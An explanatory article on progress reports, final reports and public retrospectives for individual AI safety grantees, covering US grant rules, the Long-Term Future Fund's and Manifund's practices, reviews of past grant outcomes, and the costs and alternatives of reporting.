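# Progress reports and public retrospectives for individual AI safety grantees

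## What must individual grantees report, and to whom?

AI safety covers research, policy work and outreach that aim to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Several funders in the field support individuals as well as organisations. A typical individual grant pays one person tens of thousands of dollars to spend a few months running a research project, learning a new specialism or making something for the public. The grantee may have no employer, and so no manager to follow the work from week to week or finance office to keep the receipts.

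Until August 2026, a main source of money for individual AI safety grantees was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). It was one of the EA Funds, which were donation pools at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find ways to do the most good with limited resources. EA Funds' *November 2020* (2020) lists grants of $44,668 for Lee Sharkey to research ways of monitoring artificial agents, up to $55,000 for David Bernard to test how the accuracy of impact forecasts varies with their time frame, and up to $40,000 for an unnamed PhD student's career in technical AI safety.

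Manifund, a charity that gives budgets to "regrantors" who make grants on their own judgement, often pays less. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants totalling $5.1 million, including grants to organisations, for an average of about $15,000. Recent entries range from $500 for emergency travel to a conference to $32,000 for a three-month career change into AI safety research and software engineering.

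After paying out a grant, a funder can learn what came of it from published work, other people in the field, or the grantee. The simplest use of a grantee's report is to show that the money was spent as the agreement specified, which takes only a few lines and some records. To decide whether to fund another six months, a funder needs much more detail about that person's work. Learning which kinds of grant succeed is harder still, because it requires comparable reports from many grantees, including people whose projects failed and who will never apply again.

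Four documents come up repeatedly, and their names are easy to confuse.

| Document | Writer | Reader | Content and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress report | Grantee | Funder | Work and spending so far, during the grant |
| Final report | Grantee | Funder, or anyone if the grantee posts it | Results and spending, when the grant ends |
| Public retrospective | Grantee | Anyone | What the grant produced, what failed and what the grantee learned |
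| Payout report | Funder | Donors and the public | Which grants the funder made, usually with reasons, when the money goes out |

A funder writes a payout report when the work has barely begun, so the report describes hopes rather than results. In *Review of Past Grants*, a post on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, Nicolae (2024) complained that EA Funds had published payout reports for years but donors had little information about how the grants turned out.

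### The legal minimum

In the United States, the minimum reporting requirement depends on the type of funder. Private foundations, which are typically funded by one family or company, face the stricter rules. Under section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code, a foundation owes a 20 per cent excise tax on a grant to an individual for travel, study or similar purposes unless the Internal Revenue Service has approved its grantmaking procedure in advance and the grant fits one of a few permitted types. The type closest to an AI safety grant is for achieving a specific objective, producing a report or similar product, or improving a scientific, teaching or comparable skill.

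For that type of grant, Treasury regulation 53.4945-4 says the foundation must require the grantee to report at least once a year on the use of the funds and on progress towards the grant's purpose. When the work ends, the grantee must also send a final report that describes what they accomplished and accounts for the money. If the reports, or their absence, suggest misuse, the foundation must investigate and, as far as it can, withhold further payments in the meantime. A four-month grant ends before an annual report is due, so it requires only the final report.

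Public charities, which draw on many donors, fall outside section 4945. Revenue Ruling 56-304, from 1956, directs them to keep records of each individual recipient's name and address, the amount, the purpose, the method of selection, and any relationship between the recipient and the charity's insiders or large donors. A charity can record all of this when it pays the grant. It must still be able to show that its money served charitable ends. A report from the grantee is an obvious way to do so, but the ruling does not call for one. Neither set of rules requires grantees to publish anything.

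EA Funds and Manifund both raise money from many donors and count as public charities, so they can largely decide what to ask of grantees.

### A Long-Term Future Fund grant, from agreement to renewal

The LTFF asked for more than the 1956 ruling requires. A staff member described the terms in a 2024 reply to a comment on *Review of Past Grants*. Every grantee signed an agreement covering the grant's purpose, permitted and prohibited uses, record-keeping, monitoring, and when the fund could recover its money. Grantees then sent a progress report every six months. For a grant of six months or less, that schedule produces a single report near the end, which has to serve as both the progress report and the final report.

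Contact outside the reports was mostly voluntary. The fund had experimented with office hours, which some grantees used to discuss their progress, and it expected to hold more intensive check-ins with some speculative projects. Grantees also often contacted the fund unprompted to ask whether they could repurpose a grant, or to offer money back when they felt they had underperformed.

By December 2020, all Long-Term Future Fund grantees had to submit progress reports documenting how they had spent their money. Adam Gleave, one of the fund's five volunteer managers, said this in an EA Forum Q&A that month, when a reader asked how the fund monitored the outcomes of grants, especially grants to individuals. He described the reports as part of due diligence by CEA, the charity that housed the fund.

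An account of spending reveals little when the grantee is a researcher living on the grant, because most of the money is the researcher's own pay and goes on rent and food whether or not the research succeeds. The research output is more informative, and the LTFF examined it most closely when a grantee applied for more funding. One of its managers had planned to work this way in 2019. He wrote on the forum that the managers lacked the time for proper follow-up, so he would examine a past grant in detail when the grantee reapplied. He expected many grantees to reapply, which would give good coverage, and he thought he would judge more carefully when he had a real decision to make.

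By the end of 2020, the fund was evaluating applicants' past work in detail when they applied for renewal, as planned. Gleave noted that the bar for renewals tended to be higher than for first grants. The fund was willing to back projects that would probably fail, an approach called hits-based giving, but it did not want to keep funding a project that clearly was not working. Robert Miles, first funded in April 2019, and Joe Collman, first funded that November, both won renewals in the late 2020 round.

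This system gave detailed scrutiny only to the grants of people who wanted to continue and thought they had a case, which is a poor sample for learning which grants work. Gleave expected most grants to individuals never to lead to a renewal, because they paid for one-off projects or career changes. Someone who finished a career change and took a job had no reason to reapply, and neither did someone who gave up. Both would have sent in a report, but neither report would have prompted a close reading.

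Gleave acknowledged part of this. He wanted the fund to be more systematic, but thought many of its grants were too small to justify evaluating every one in detail. In the meantime, the managers informally reviewed grants that had been controversial or seemed to have gone very well or very badly. For a more thorough review, he favored picking a subset of grants according to the review's purpose. If the fund wanted to improve future decisions, he thought it should study grants its managers had disagreed about or that it hoped to replicate. Accountability to donors called for studying grants that donors had objected to or where a manager might have had a conflict of interest.

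Readers also had little to compare a report with. The managers scored each proposal from −5 to +5 before funding it, and sometimes noted informally what would persuade them that a grant had been a good idea, but they made no formal forecasts of outcomes. Oliver Habryka, another manager, explained in the same discussion that writing a useful set of forecasts for his own project, the website LessWrong, usually took him at least five to ten hours. That much time would be hard to justify for a $20,000 grant. But without at least an informal note, a reader has to decide after the fact what success would have looked like.

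The volume grew later. In their payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues counted 327 grants paid out, or about twenty a month. Even one report per grant would have meant reading about one every working day.

Almost none of this reached the public, though occasionally a payout report appeared late enough to include some results. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (2024), the entry for a student named Gabe draws on his progress report. The grant had let him do research and schoolwork instead of part-time jobs. He had produced several publications, been accepted by four of the six PhD programmes he applied to, and finished his degree in March instead of June, so he would not need the full amount. The report was useful to the fund, which learned what had happened and saved money, and readers saw these details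 because the fund chose to publish them.

Of the grantees covered by the 2022–23 payout report, 52 asked the fund to leave them out of its public write-ups, and it did. Their grants totaled $1.41 million and made up roughly one in six of the grants the fund paid. The request did not change what they had to report to the fund privately.

A funder can also find out what grantees went on to do without asking for a report. In *All of calebp's Comments + Replies*, calebp, a member of the fund's staff, described spending around twenty minutes looking up about 18 people who had received early-career grants from the LTFF. At least 14 were doing work he considered clearly relevant to AI safety or neighbouring causes. He couldn't quickly tell what the other four were doing, but said he could have emailed them. The check is quick and probably worth repeating on a larger sample, but it doesn't show whether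 the grants contributed to what people ended up doing. Another forum user pointed out that people who win LTFF grants are already persistent and accomplished.

### What changed in August 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in August 2026, having made more than 820 grants since 2017 for a total of just under $35 million, according to EA Funds. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives its outgoing lead's account of why the managers decided to step back. One reason was that some grants, including those to individuals, took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal risk for CEA, and he had been adjusting what he would consider to fit CEA's operational limits. A charity in that position has good reason to want paperwork from the people it pays, whether or not the fund's managers think it is useful.

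Its successor at EA Funds is the Transformative AI Fund, which makes early-stage grants to individuals and new projects. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* gives the usual grant size as $10,000 to $150,000. In the launch announcement, EA Funds promised public reports, initially quarterly, with figures broken down by cause area, grant size and impact assessment, as well as write-ups of representative grants and why the fund made them. The totals will include grants that need privacy, but the public database will not. EA Funds promised to publish the first report before the end of 2026 and invited readers to judge the fund by its reports.

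These are promises about what the funder will publish. Payout reports already contain most of what is listed, though "impact assessment" could mean more. EA Funds also tells donors that the new team tracks outcomes, which would require information from grantees, but its announcement of the fund gave no schedule or format for collecting any. CEA's existing requirement for progress reports may well carry over, since the new fund is also housed there. The manager who wrote the 2019 plan had raised the idea of employing someone half-time to follow up with grantees, among other tasks. Staffing may be less of an obstacle now, since the new fund has a full-time head and is hiring a programme officer, whereas the LTFF relied largely on people with other jobs.

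About three-quarters of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money, some $2.8 million, went towards existing applications and similar projects, much of it through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that Habryka started. Evaluators on the platform rank projects, and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow and how closely. Funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. The first round was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million, and individuals could apply. The fund explained the ranking, cost-splitting and fees in some detail but gave no reporting terms. Those terms will matter more than they did at a single fund, because a researcher whose six months of pay come from four donors could owe either one report to the platform or four reports to donors with different questions.

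### Manifund's public project pages

Unlike the LTFF, Manifund has grantees report publicly. Each project has a public page where the applicant describes the plan, donors and regrantors often explain why they are giving, and the grantee later posts progress updates and a final report. Anyone can reply to these posts. The regranting record also lists the date, amount and regrantor for every grant, so readers can compare the original reasons for a grant with its results.

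The final report is short, with one field for a description of results and another for a spending breakdown. Remmelt Ellen, who coordinates AI Safety Camp, a programme that hosts AI safety projects, filed one for the camp's tenth edition. For results, he stated only that the edition had run as planned and linked to the projects' outputs. He listed $189,000 in spending: $110,000 in salaries for three organisers, $76,000 in stipends, $2,000 in reimbursements to the team and $1,000 for software.

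A donor can use this to check that the event took place and see roughly where the money went, but has to follow the link and read the projects to judge whether they were any good. For a lone researcher, the breakdown would often be a single line for living costs, and the report's usefulness would depend almost entirely on how much the grantee wrote under results.

Each user's Manifund profile also shows their transactions, including donations to their projects and withdrawals to their bank. This provides part of the spending check with no work from the grantee, although a withdrawal shows only that money left the platform.

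When grantees publish their reports, they are also writing for potential donors. Ellen posted two progress updates on the tenth edition before the final report. The first thanked donors, explained that the organisers had found enough money to cover back pay and salaries, and asked for more to pay participants' stipends. The second announced the fundraiser for the next edition. An LTFF grantee reporting privately to the fund might also have been hoping for a renewal, but any potential donor can read a Manifund grantee's updates.

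## Do reports show which grants failed?

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere tried to find out how past LTFF grants had gone without using the reports that grantees sent in. He took the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, whose grantees had all had at least two years to produce something, and briefly searched for each one on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum. He mostly did not contact them, partly to save effort and partly to see how much an outsider could learn unaided. He judged each grant by whether it had achieved its stated purpose or, after a change of plan, something similarly valuable.

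The review covered 23 grants worth $803,650. He left out five more, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven grants met or beat expectations and six fell short. The remaining six took 36 per cent of the money, and a search finds almost nothing from them, so whether the overall record is good depends mostly on how they turned out.

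| If the six unknown grants are | Share of grants that met expectations | Share of money that met expectations |
|---|---|---|
| counted as failures | 11 of 23 (48%) | $325,750 of $803,650 (41%) |
| left out | 11 of 17 (65%) | $325,750 of $515,750 (63%) |
| counted as successes | 17 of 23 (74%) | $613,650 of $803,650 (76%) |

A critic could use the top row to argue that most of the money didn't achieve what the fund hoped, and a supporter could use the bottom row to argue that three-quarters of it did. The gap is wider when measured by money than by number of grants because the grants with unknown outcomes were larger, averaging about $48,000 against $30,000 for the rest.

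Sempere at first took silence as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found that several grantees had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to judge. Counting all six unknown grants as failures therefore understates the success rate, while leaving them out probably overstates it, because that assumes they succeeded as often as the others, and a project that produces nothing is especially likely to leave no trace. The true share of grants that met expectations is probably between 48 and 65 per cent, although with only six unknowns it could easily fall outside that range.

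His commentary gives a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent, which is lower than any figure in the table. He may have kept the five excluded grants in the total, which would make the rate 39 per cent by number of grants (11 of 28) and 33 per cent by dollars ($325,750 of $998,650). He found the rate disappointing at first but thought it might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. A count of successes can't show whether it was, because it leaves out how valuable each one was. The table would look the same even if one of the 23 grants had been worth more than all the others together.

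The two verdicts that the reviewer published in full show how much the evidence depended on the grantee. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI safety, and his audience was easy to measure. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Vyacheslav Matyuhin received $50,000 for a community hub in Moscow. The hub's website was in Russian, so the reviewer wrote to Matyuhin, who replied that the grant had kept the hub running until 2020 and that it had since become financially independent. The reviewer rated this grant "as successful as expected", largely on Matyuhin's word.

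A short report from each of the six silent grantees would have closed much of the gap in the same way. Sempere suggested that future reviews could draw on the accounts grantees already sent to CEA. He shared a fuller, grant-by-grant version of his review with some of the fund's managers but did not publish it, to spare the grantees.

Results this old may also be a poor guide to later grants. Readers pointed out at the time that the LTFF had changed a good deal between 2018 and 2021. Giving What We Can, which evaluates funds for donors, decided in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it could not rely on its evaluation of the LTFF to judge the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and a different scope.

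### The $100,000 video game

In July 2022, the LTFF approved $100,000 for Lone Pine Games to develop and market a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of designing an AI system that will let people switch it off. Nearly two years later, Nicolae searched for the game and reported in *Review of Past Grants* that the only mention of it online was EA Funds' own entry for the grant. The company had released one game, a city-building simulator called NewCity, in 2020. It had since stopped developing NewCity and put the source code online.

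The fund manager who had been the main evaluator replied in the comments that the creator did not seem to have done very much with the grant, which made it a bad one in retrospect, though something might still come of it. The manager would probably not make the grant again. But it was made when money was abundant and good projects were hard to find, and most early-stage ventures like this fail. At market rates, $100,000 pays for two to five months of a competent software engineer's time.

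Another commenter thought this defence worked better for career changes and research than for a product. A funder that pays for a game should usually receive a game, even though nobody can predict whether it will find an audience.

The case can't show how common such failures were, because Nicolae picked it from the grants database, choosing a company to avoid singling out a person. The post mentions many other disappointing grants, some of them worse. They went to video makers who had published very little, people changing careers, and independent researchers without papers. A member of the fund's staff asked for a list of these grants to check against the internal progress reports, since a large mismatch would mean the fund had to explain its grants better.

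The fund's six-monthly reports did not prevent the loss. No part of the payment depended on reaching a milestone, so a report that the work had stalled would not have stopped any money. Reports did affect later decisions. A staff member was no longer keen on grants of this type, partly because progress reports showed that the few the fund had made rarely worked out. Donors learned this only because an outsider complained.

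A funder that wants a report to protect its money can use staged payment, splitting the grant and releasing each part when the grantee reaches an agreed milestone. Suppose the fund had paid $25,000 at the start, $35,000 for a playable prototype and $40,000 on release. If the company had never built a prototype, the fund would have kept $75,000. The LTFF had used staged payment for other grants, and the staff member thought it might have been a good idea here.

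The difficulty is agreeing on the milestones. The same staff member was working out criteria with several applicants and found that it doubled the usual time for evaluating an application. That may be worth doing for a $100,000 grant, but it is harder to justify for the fund's median grant, which was then about $33,000. Milestones also suit a game better than research. It is easy to check whether a prototype runs, but a researcher who finds after two months that an idea is wrong may have done good work and still miss the next payment. Someone living on the grant also can't easily wait to be paid until the funder has checked a milestone.

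The alternative is clawback, in which the funder pays first and recovers money later under terms in the grant agreement. The LTFF's agreements often allowed this when progress was unsatisfactory. The staff member was nervous about using that clause unless both sides had defined satisfactory progress in advance, which takes much the same work as setting milestones. Clawback was much easier to defend when a grantee had spent the money on something other than the agreed purpose.

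One commenter suggested a simpler test for grants that produce nothing. The grantee should at least show that they put in a reasonable amount of time, perhaps 0.4 to 0.5 of a working year for a grant like this one. If they had not, the fund could treat the shortfall as unauthorised use. The staff member agreed, and believed that the game's developer had put in the promised hours. The test is easy to apply and would identify someone who took the money and did little, but it would not have recovered anything in this case.

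### What did the fund expect?

The evaluator's strongest defence was that such projects normally fail. That may well be true, but without a forecast from July 2022, nobody can tell whether the fund thought the game had a 10 or an 80 per cent chance of appearing. A critic in the same discussion argued that if a fund expects most of its grants to fail, no single failure counts as a mistake it can learn from. Another commenter wanted funders to label their long shots in advance, so that they could not apply the label afterwards to whatever failed.

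Forecasts would help with both complaints, though only across many grants. If managers gave each of twenty independent projects a 20 per cent chance of success and all twenty failed, they would have good reason to think they had been too optimistic, because bad luck alone would produce that result only about 1 per cent of the time.

The LTFF's managers discussed forecasting in their 2020 Q&A. Habryka thought it would be even harder for a fund than it had been for him at LessWrong, because five managers who often disagreed would have to settle on a precise wording for each question. A reader replied that they did not have to agree, since each manager could forecast whichever questions they liked and the fund could discard any that turned out to be badly worded.

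Another participant proposed a much quicker version, in which each manager would estimate how likely they were to still be very excited about the grant in 12, 24 or 120 months. This takes a minute or two and needs no definition of success. But managers would be judging their own grants, and people find reasons to stay pleased with their decisions. A further suggestion was to forecast a trusted outsider's opinion, such as the chance that a named person would rate the grant at least seven out of ten a year later. This would add little work if that person was likely to hear about the project anyway.

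If the fund knew how its grants had turned out, including those whose recipients never came back, even the scores managers already gave to proposals could be useful. Grants with widely varying scores might show whether the fund should back anything one manager loved or stick to proposals most of them liked.

This matters at least as much for the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds describes the fund's money as "tolerant of failure", and a quick forecast for each grant would let it check later how much failure it had meant to tolerate.

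### How funders choose which results to publish

The LTFF agreed that it should publish more about how its grants turned out. It had commissioned some evaluation work but was unhappy with the result, and in 2024 a staff member hoped to prioritize a better attempt over the next six months. The fund published outcomes mostly as notes attached to payout reports. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023), for example, an evaluator who had written warmly about the team behind Manifold, a prediction-market site, added in June that they had grown more confused about the grant's value. Such updates are useful to donors, but they appear only when a manager happens to revisit an old entry.

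The payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, has more on outcomes. It describes seven grants at length. Besides the entry on the student whose progress report saved the fund money, three entries include results from the funded work. Joshua Clymer had spent $1,500 on computing time and published a paper and a benchmark, a standard test for AI models. Logan Smith's team had found a way to pick out interpretable features inside language models. Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid had received $40,000 to turn their research into academic publications. They had put two papers online, but no conference or journal had accepted either yet.

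That last result is the closest any of the three comes to a disappointment. Zhang and colleagues chose the seven grants because they were interesting and covered a wide range of the fund's work, and warned that they were probably unrepresentative of its average grant. The report lists about 120 other grants with only a name, an amount and a purpose. Another 13 grantees, who received $529,819 in total, asked the fund to leave them out. Readers therefore can't use the seven entries to estimate how often the fund's grants failed. The notes are still useful because they are candid about individual cases. For example, the report includes a senior AI safety researcher's objection, made before publication, that it overrated Smith's work compared with similar research at Anthropic.

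In *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025), published by Manifund, Jesse Richardson discussed three regrants he liked and three he thought were poor fits: $200,000 to Epoch AI for a new benchmark, $250,000 to the Center for AI Safety for a publishing platform, and $100,000 to the policy group SaferAI. Richardson had recently joined Manifund's staff and described his views as low-confidence.

None of these was a grant to an individual, and none had clearly failed. The publishing platform had launched two weeks earlier, and the SaferAI grant was only a few months old. Richardson mainly objected that regrantors ought to find new projects that other funders have missed, while these groups already had other funders. Dan Hendrycks, the regrantor for the platform, also headed the organisation receiving the money. He disputed the choice and suggested an older grant of his that had had time to prove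 itself. The review is a useful guide to what Manifund wants from its regrantors, but one of the favourites is more informative about failure. Gavin Leech had raised money for a survey of AI safety research, including $9,000 from regrantors. The survey came out, but it drew about half as many upvotes as the previous year's, a planned report for policymakers never appeared, and one of the regrantors who paid for it was less impressed than the reviewer.

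Manifund picked only successes for its 2026 fundraising appeal. Its staff asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank past regrants with hindsight, and published six entries from the top eight. One was $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness by Rob Long, who went on to found an organisation that has raised more than $2 million. The appeal quotes his final report, in which he called the grant "absolutely clutch". The six entries cover around 3 per cent of the 201 projects the regranting programme had backed by July 2026.

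Manifund argued that a few successes can prove the value of a programme that makes risky bets. Its main example was $143,000 that regrantors gave in 2023 to Timaeus, a research group that later merged into an organisation called Resolution and shared in a $160 million grant. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* calculates the return from the $599,700 that Timaeus raised from all donors in 2023. If Timaeus deserves 20 per cent of the credit for the later grant, its share is $32 million, or 53 times what it raised that year. At that ratio, the original $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that the regranting programme had cost to date.

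The argument is sound in principle, since one large enough success can outweigh any number of failures. The figures are less secure, because the calculation treats each year's donations as a single investment round, assumes that the group sold the same share of its future impact each time, and values the research by how much money its authors later raised. It also depends heavily on the 20 per cent. If Timaeus deserves less than about 14 per cent of the credit, the grant no longer covers the programme's cost. Even if every assumption holds, donors learn only that the programme was worth its cost, not which of the other 200 projects wasted money. Manifund's record is public, so anyone could draw a random sample of those projects and check.

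The blogger Scott Alexander came closest to a full count. His programme, ACX Grants, has given about $3 million to projects in many fields, including AI safety. He asked the grantees from both rounds for news, and *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025) has an entry for each of the 73 grants, whether or not the grantee replied. This includes a few grantees who asked him to keep the details private.

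According to his notes, 17 of the 73 grantees (23 per cent) sent nothing. One other request got lost. Older grantees were much less likely to reply, with 13 of the 40 from the 2021 round sending nothing, compared with four of the 33 from 2024. Some of the older group had already sent an update in 2022 and may have felt that was enough. Many people also told him that his request had gone to their spam folder.

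Alexander then looked up most of the silent grantees and found a mix of results similar to that in the LTFF review. At least six had visibly made progress. Luca De Leo, who had received a grant to get started in AI safety research, was running the AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires. Others had slowed or stopped, including a forecasting wiki with little activity and an open-source vaccine project with nothing on its website about events after 2022. He could find nothing about two political projects.

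Because Alexander had asked everyone, he also heard about failures from the people responsible for them. One researcher found that his project would take more work than the programme could fund, and returned the money. Another had hoped to influence how the World Health Organization selects flu strains for vaccines, but concluded after attending its meetings that this was not feasible. A third had found no farmland for a land-reform experiment. None of these would have appeared in a list of highlights, and a web search would probably have missed all three. Alexander also learned of a success he had not noticed. A project he funded to replicate psychology studies had been running for years and had completed eleven replications.

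Because he had an entry for every grant, not just a selection of highlights, he could compare types of grantee. He was disappointed to find that people with strong credentials had usually done better than small, informal start-ups. Lobbying and advocacy groups impressed him most, but he wondered whether lobbyists were simply better than scientists at making their work sound successful. He was least sure about the science grants, because many of those grantees had published papers but he could not tell whether the papers had changed anything.

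## What does reporting cost, and which work does it favour?

A report from every grantee would fill most of the gaps in these reviews, but reports take time to write and read. Suppose a grant of $40,000 pays for 1,000 hours of work, or about six months, so that each hour of the grantee's time costs $40. The grant size is close to the LTFF's average, which one of its managers gave in the comments on *Review of Past Grants*.

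| Time spent on the report | Cost | Share of a $40,000 grant | Share of a $5,000 grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $160 | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| 10 hours | $400 | 1% | 8% |
| 25 hours | $1,000 | 2.5% | 20% |

A report that takes four hours barely matters on a $40,000 grant, but it would use up almost a third of a $500 travel grant like the one in Manifund's records.

Reading reports takes less time than writing them, but the work falls on fewer people. Spending an hour on each of the LTFF's 820 grants would take about 20 working weeks. That would have been easy to manage if the grants had been spread evenly over nine years, but their number rose sharply. In 2020, the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants. In the year to March 2023, it received 878 and made 263. An hour for each of that year's grants would have come to about five hours a week. Fund managers generally worked between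 three and ten hours a week, so this would have taken up roughly all of one manager's time.

Spending those hours would have left less time to evaluate new applications, and some applicants with urgent deadlines were already not getting answers in time. The fund's chair had stopped requiring detailed payout reports for the same reason. She thought it was too bad that fewer came out, but preferred to spend the time making more good grants.

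### When is a report worth its cost?

A report is worthwhile if the chance that it changes a decision, multiplied by the gain from the better decision, exceeds the cost of the writer's and reader's time. Suppose the grantee in the example applies for another $40,000. They spend four hours on a report, at $40 an hour, and a manager spends one hour reading it, at $60 an hour, for a total of $220. Suppose also that the project has stalled, and that another six months of it would be worth half as much as the fund's next-best use of the money. Moving the $40,000 would then gain the fund $20,000, so the report is worthwhile if it has more than a 1.1 per cent chance of prompting the move.

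A report that takes 25 hours to write and three to read costs $1,180, and needs a 5.9 per cent chance of leading to a better decision to justify that cost. It is worth requesting instead of a shorter report only if the extra detail makes a better decision almost five percentage points more likely. That is possible for a complicated project, but a manager can often tell from a page or two whether the work has stalled.

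If a grantee never reapplies, their report can't improve a renewal decision, so its value comes from what the fund learns by combining it with others. The LTFF paid out about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023. Short reports on all 263 grants, at $220 each, would have cost about $58,000. To recover that, the fund would have had to use its next $9.1 million 0.6 per cent better. Long reports would have cost about $310,000, and the fund would have had to use the money 3.4 per cent better. Progress reports did influence the fund in this way when they put a staff member off grants like the one for the video game.

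A report that nobody reads can't improve a decision, however short it is. It might still deter misuse, since people may be more careful with money they know they will have to account for, but a few lines would probably do that as well as ten pages.

A funder can also pay an outside evaluator. One commenter on *Review of Past Grants* suggested spending 2 per cent of a fund's money on this. For a fund that gives away $1 million a year, that would provide $60,000 to assess three years of grants, which the commenter thought would cover four to six months of a very competent person's time. Another commenter thought 2 to 8 per cent of the budget was reasonable but doubted that funders would like it. On the LTFF's $9.1 million, that range would have been $182,000 to $728,000 a year, or roughly $700 to $2,800 per grant. An evaluator could do far more with this than read a short report, but at the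 upper end the fund would have made about 18 fewer average-sized grants.

A cheaper proposal in the same discussion was to email each grantee a form listing what they had promised in their application and asking how well they had done. Someone would audit a random sample of the answers to keep people honest. The reply was that self-assessments are hard to trust, and that even a quick outside check of whether a project had happened would be better. The two could be combined, since an evaluator who starts with the grantee's own answer has less to look up.

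### The case for less paperwork

Trust-based philanthropy favours flexible, multi-year funding with little paperwork, and expects funders to do more of the learning themselves. Its supporters start from an imbalance of power. Funders control the money, so nonprofits can't easily refuse a request for another report. In *The 6 Grantmaking Practices of Trust-Based Philanthropy* (2022), the Trust-Based Philanthropy Project advises funders to ask only for what they need to know and can't find out themselves, and suggests replacing written reports with meetings or calls. In a two-page statement of its approach, the project adds that funders should accept reports that grantees have written for someone else. It argues that unrestricted money encourages risk-taking, because grantees can drop a planned outcome that no longer makes sense.

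The Project believes that nonprofits spend an "inordinate" amount of time on applications and reports. Bearman had reached a similar conclusion in *Drowning in Paperwork, Distracted from Purpose* (2008), a study for Project Streamline, a coalition of grantmaker and nonprofit associations. She drew on a survey of 858 foundations and grantee surveys covering 170 foundations. Grantees spent a median of 10 hours and a mean of about 20 on a funder's reporting requirements, so a minority must have spent far more than 10.

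Bearman urged funders to consider the "net grant", the money left after subtracting the cost of getting and managing it. Small grants took about as much time as large ones, and 66 per cent of the foundations didn't adjust their requirements to the size of the grant. One nonprofit discouraged its staff from seeking grants under $25,000 because the work was rarely worth it, and many grants to individuals are smaller than that.

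Much of this effort seems to have been wasted. Bearman cites a 2004 study in which only about half of foundations used the results to guide future grants or shared them with their field. A nonprofit executive told Bearman's team, "We assume that they feed everything to a giant fiery furnace."

The burden has since fallen, at least among funders that survey their grantees. *Before and After 2020* (Malmgren, 2023) compared surveys of the grantees of 61 US funders from before the pandemic with surveys from 2021 or 2022. The median time spent on reporting and evaluation fell from eight hours a year to six. All 61 funders had chosen to commission the survey at least twice, so they probably cared more than most about what grantees thought.

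Six hours a year doesn't seem excessive for reporting to one funder. An organisation with twenty funders could spend 120 hours a year on reports, which is a heavy load, but an individual usually has only one or two funders. At $40 an hour, six hours would cost the grantee in the example $240. Applications took longer than reports in the same surveys, at a median of 15 hours, and unsuccessful applicants get nothing in return. A funder that wants to save people time might do better to shorten its application form first.

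It is less clear whether a trust-based approach produces better results. An advocate in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Next Hurdle for Trust-Based Philanthropy* said supporters were still trying to show that it works. Parts of it have spread anyway. According to Grantmakers for Effective Organizations' *2025 National Study of Philanthropic Practice* (2025), the median US grantmaker now gives 38 per cent of its grant budget as general operating support, after nearly two decades at 20 per cent.

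### What funders use instead of reports

The Esmée Fairbairn Foundation, a UK funder, explains in *Grant reporting* that it asks for no report on some small project grants and instead holds a "learning conversation" with the grantee at the end. Most of its other grantees report once a year, but can send something they have already written, such as an annual report or an update for another funder. The foundation promises to respond within a month.

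Open Society Foundations' *Grantee reporting menu* (2019) gives grantees of its economic justice programme a choice of formats, including a conversation, a blog post or the product that the grant paid for. Staff and grantees rated each format on time and learning, and the formats they learned most from generally took the most time. The foundation suggests allowing at least two hours for a conversation and also requires something in writing, so talking doesn't necessarily save time. Accepting the product as the report would suit a researcher who was funded to write a paper, but only if there is a paper to submit.

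Mei and Groleger (2025), in *Reimagining Reporting, Part 1*, surveyed 96 grantmakers that had attended events on alternative reporting. Even in this interested group, only about two-thirds accepted any alternative to their standard report. Of those that did, 91 per cent accepted spoken reports from at least some grantees. The least common formats were those that moved work to the funder, including reports that funders compile themselves from public information. About half of the respondents blamed a lack of staff time or training. calebp's quick search on past LTFF grantees was a very basic version of a funder-compiled report.

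### Does the case hold for first-time individuals?

Most of this experience comes from organisations with staff, accounts and a history of earlier grants. The head of one funder told Malmgren that flexible funding is easy if the two sides have "a great track record together". A first-time grantee has no track record with the funder, and often little elsewhere.

Even trust-based funders are more careful with newcomers. The Trust-Based Philanthropy Project notes that some start with a one-year grant while funder and grantee get to know each other. The Honnold Foundation, in a letter published in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *End Donor Dominance*, says it checks grantees extensively before paying them, then makes one-year grants before committing for longer. Many AI safety grants to individuals last six months or less, which is shorter than this trial period.

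The approach also depends on funders vetting applicants before making a grant. They can read an established charity's public accounts and ask its past funders about it. Someone just out of university may have only a CV and two references, and a fund with 878 applications and a few part-time managers can't investigate each person thoroughly. If the fund also asks for no report afterwards, it will learn almost nothing about how the money was used.

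In a small field, trust can become a preference for friends. *Skeptic's Corner*, a guide to trust-based philanthropy, asks how funders can avoid backing only people they have "chemistry" with. A former LTFF manager decided not to return to the fund partly because of doubts about moving money mostly within existing social circles with little supervision. A short written report gives grantees unknown to the fund a chance to be judged on their work.

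The legal argument for less paperwork is also weaker for individuals, because private foundations that fund individuals to do research have to collect reports. The Trust-Based Philanthropy Project's *5 Myths and Facts* (2024) says that US tax authorities require almost no documentation from foundations about their grant recipients, which is a fair point about general support for charities.

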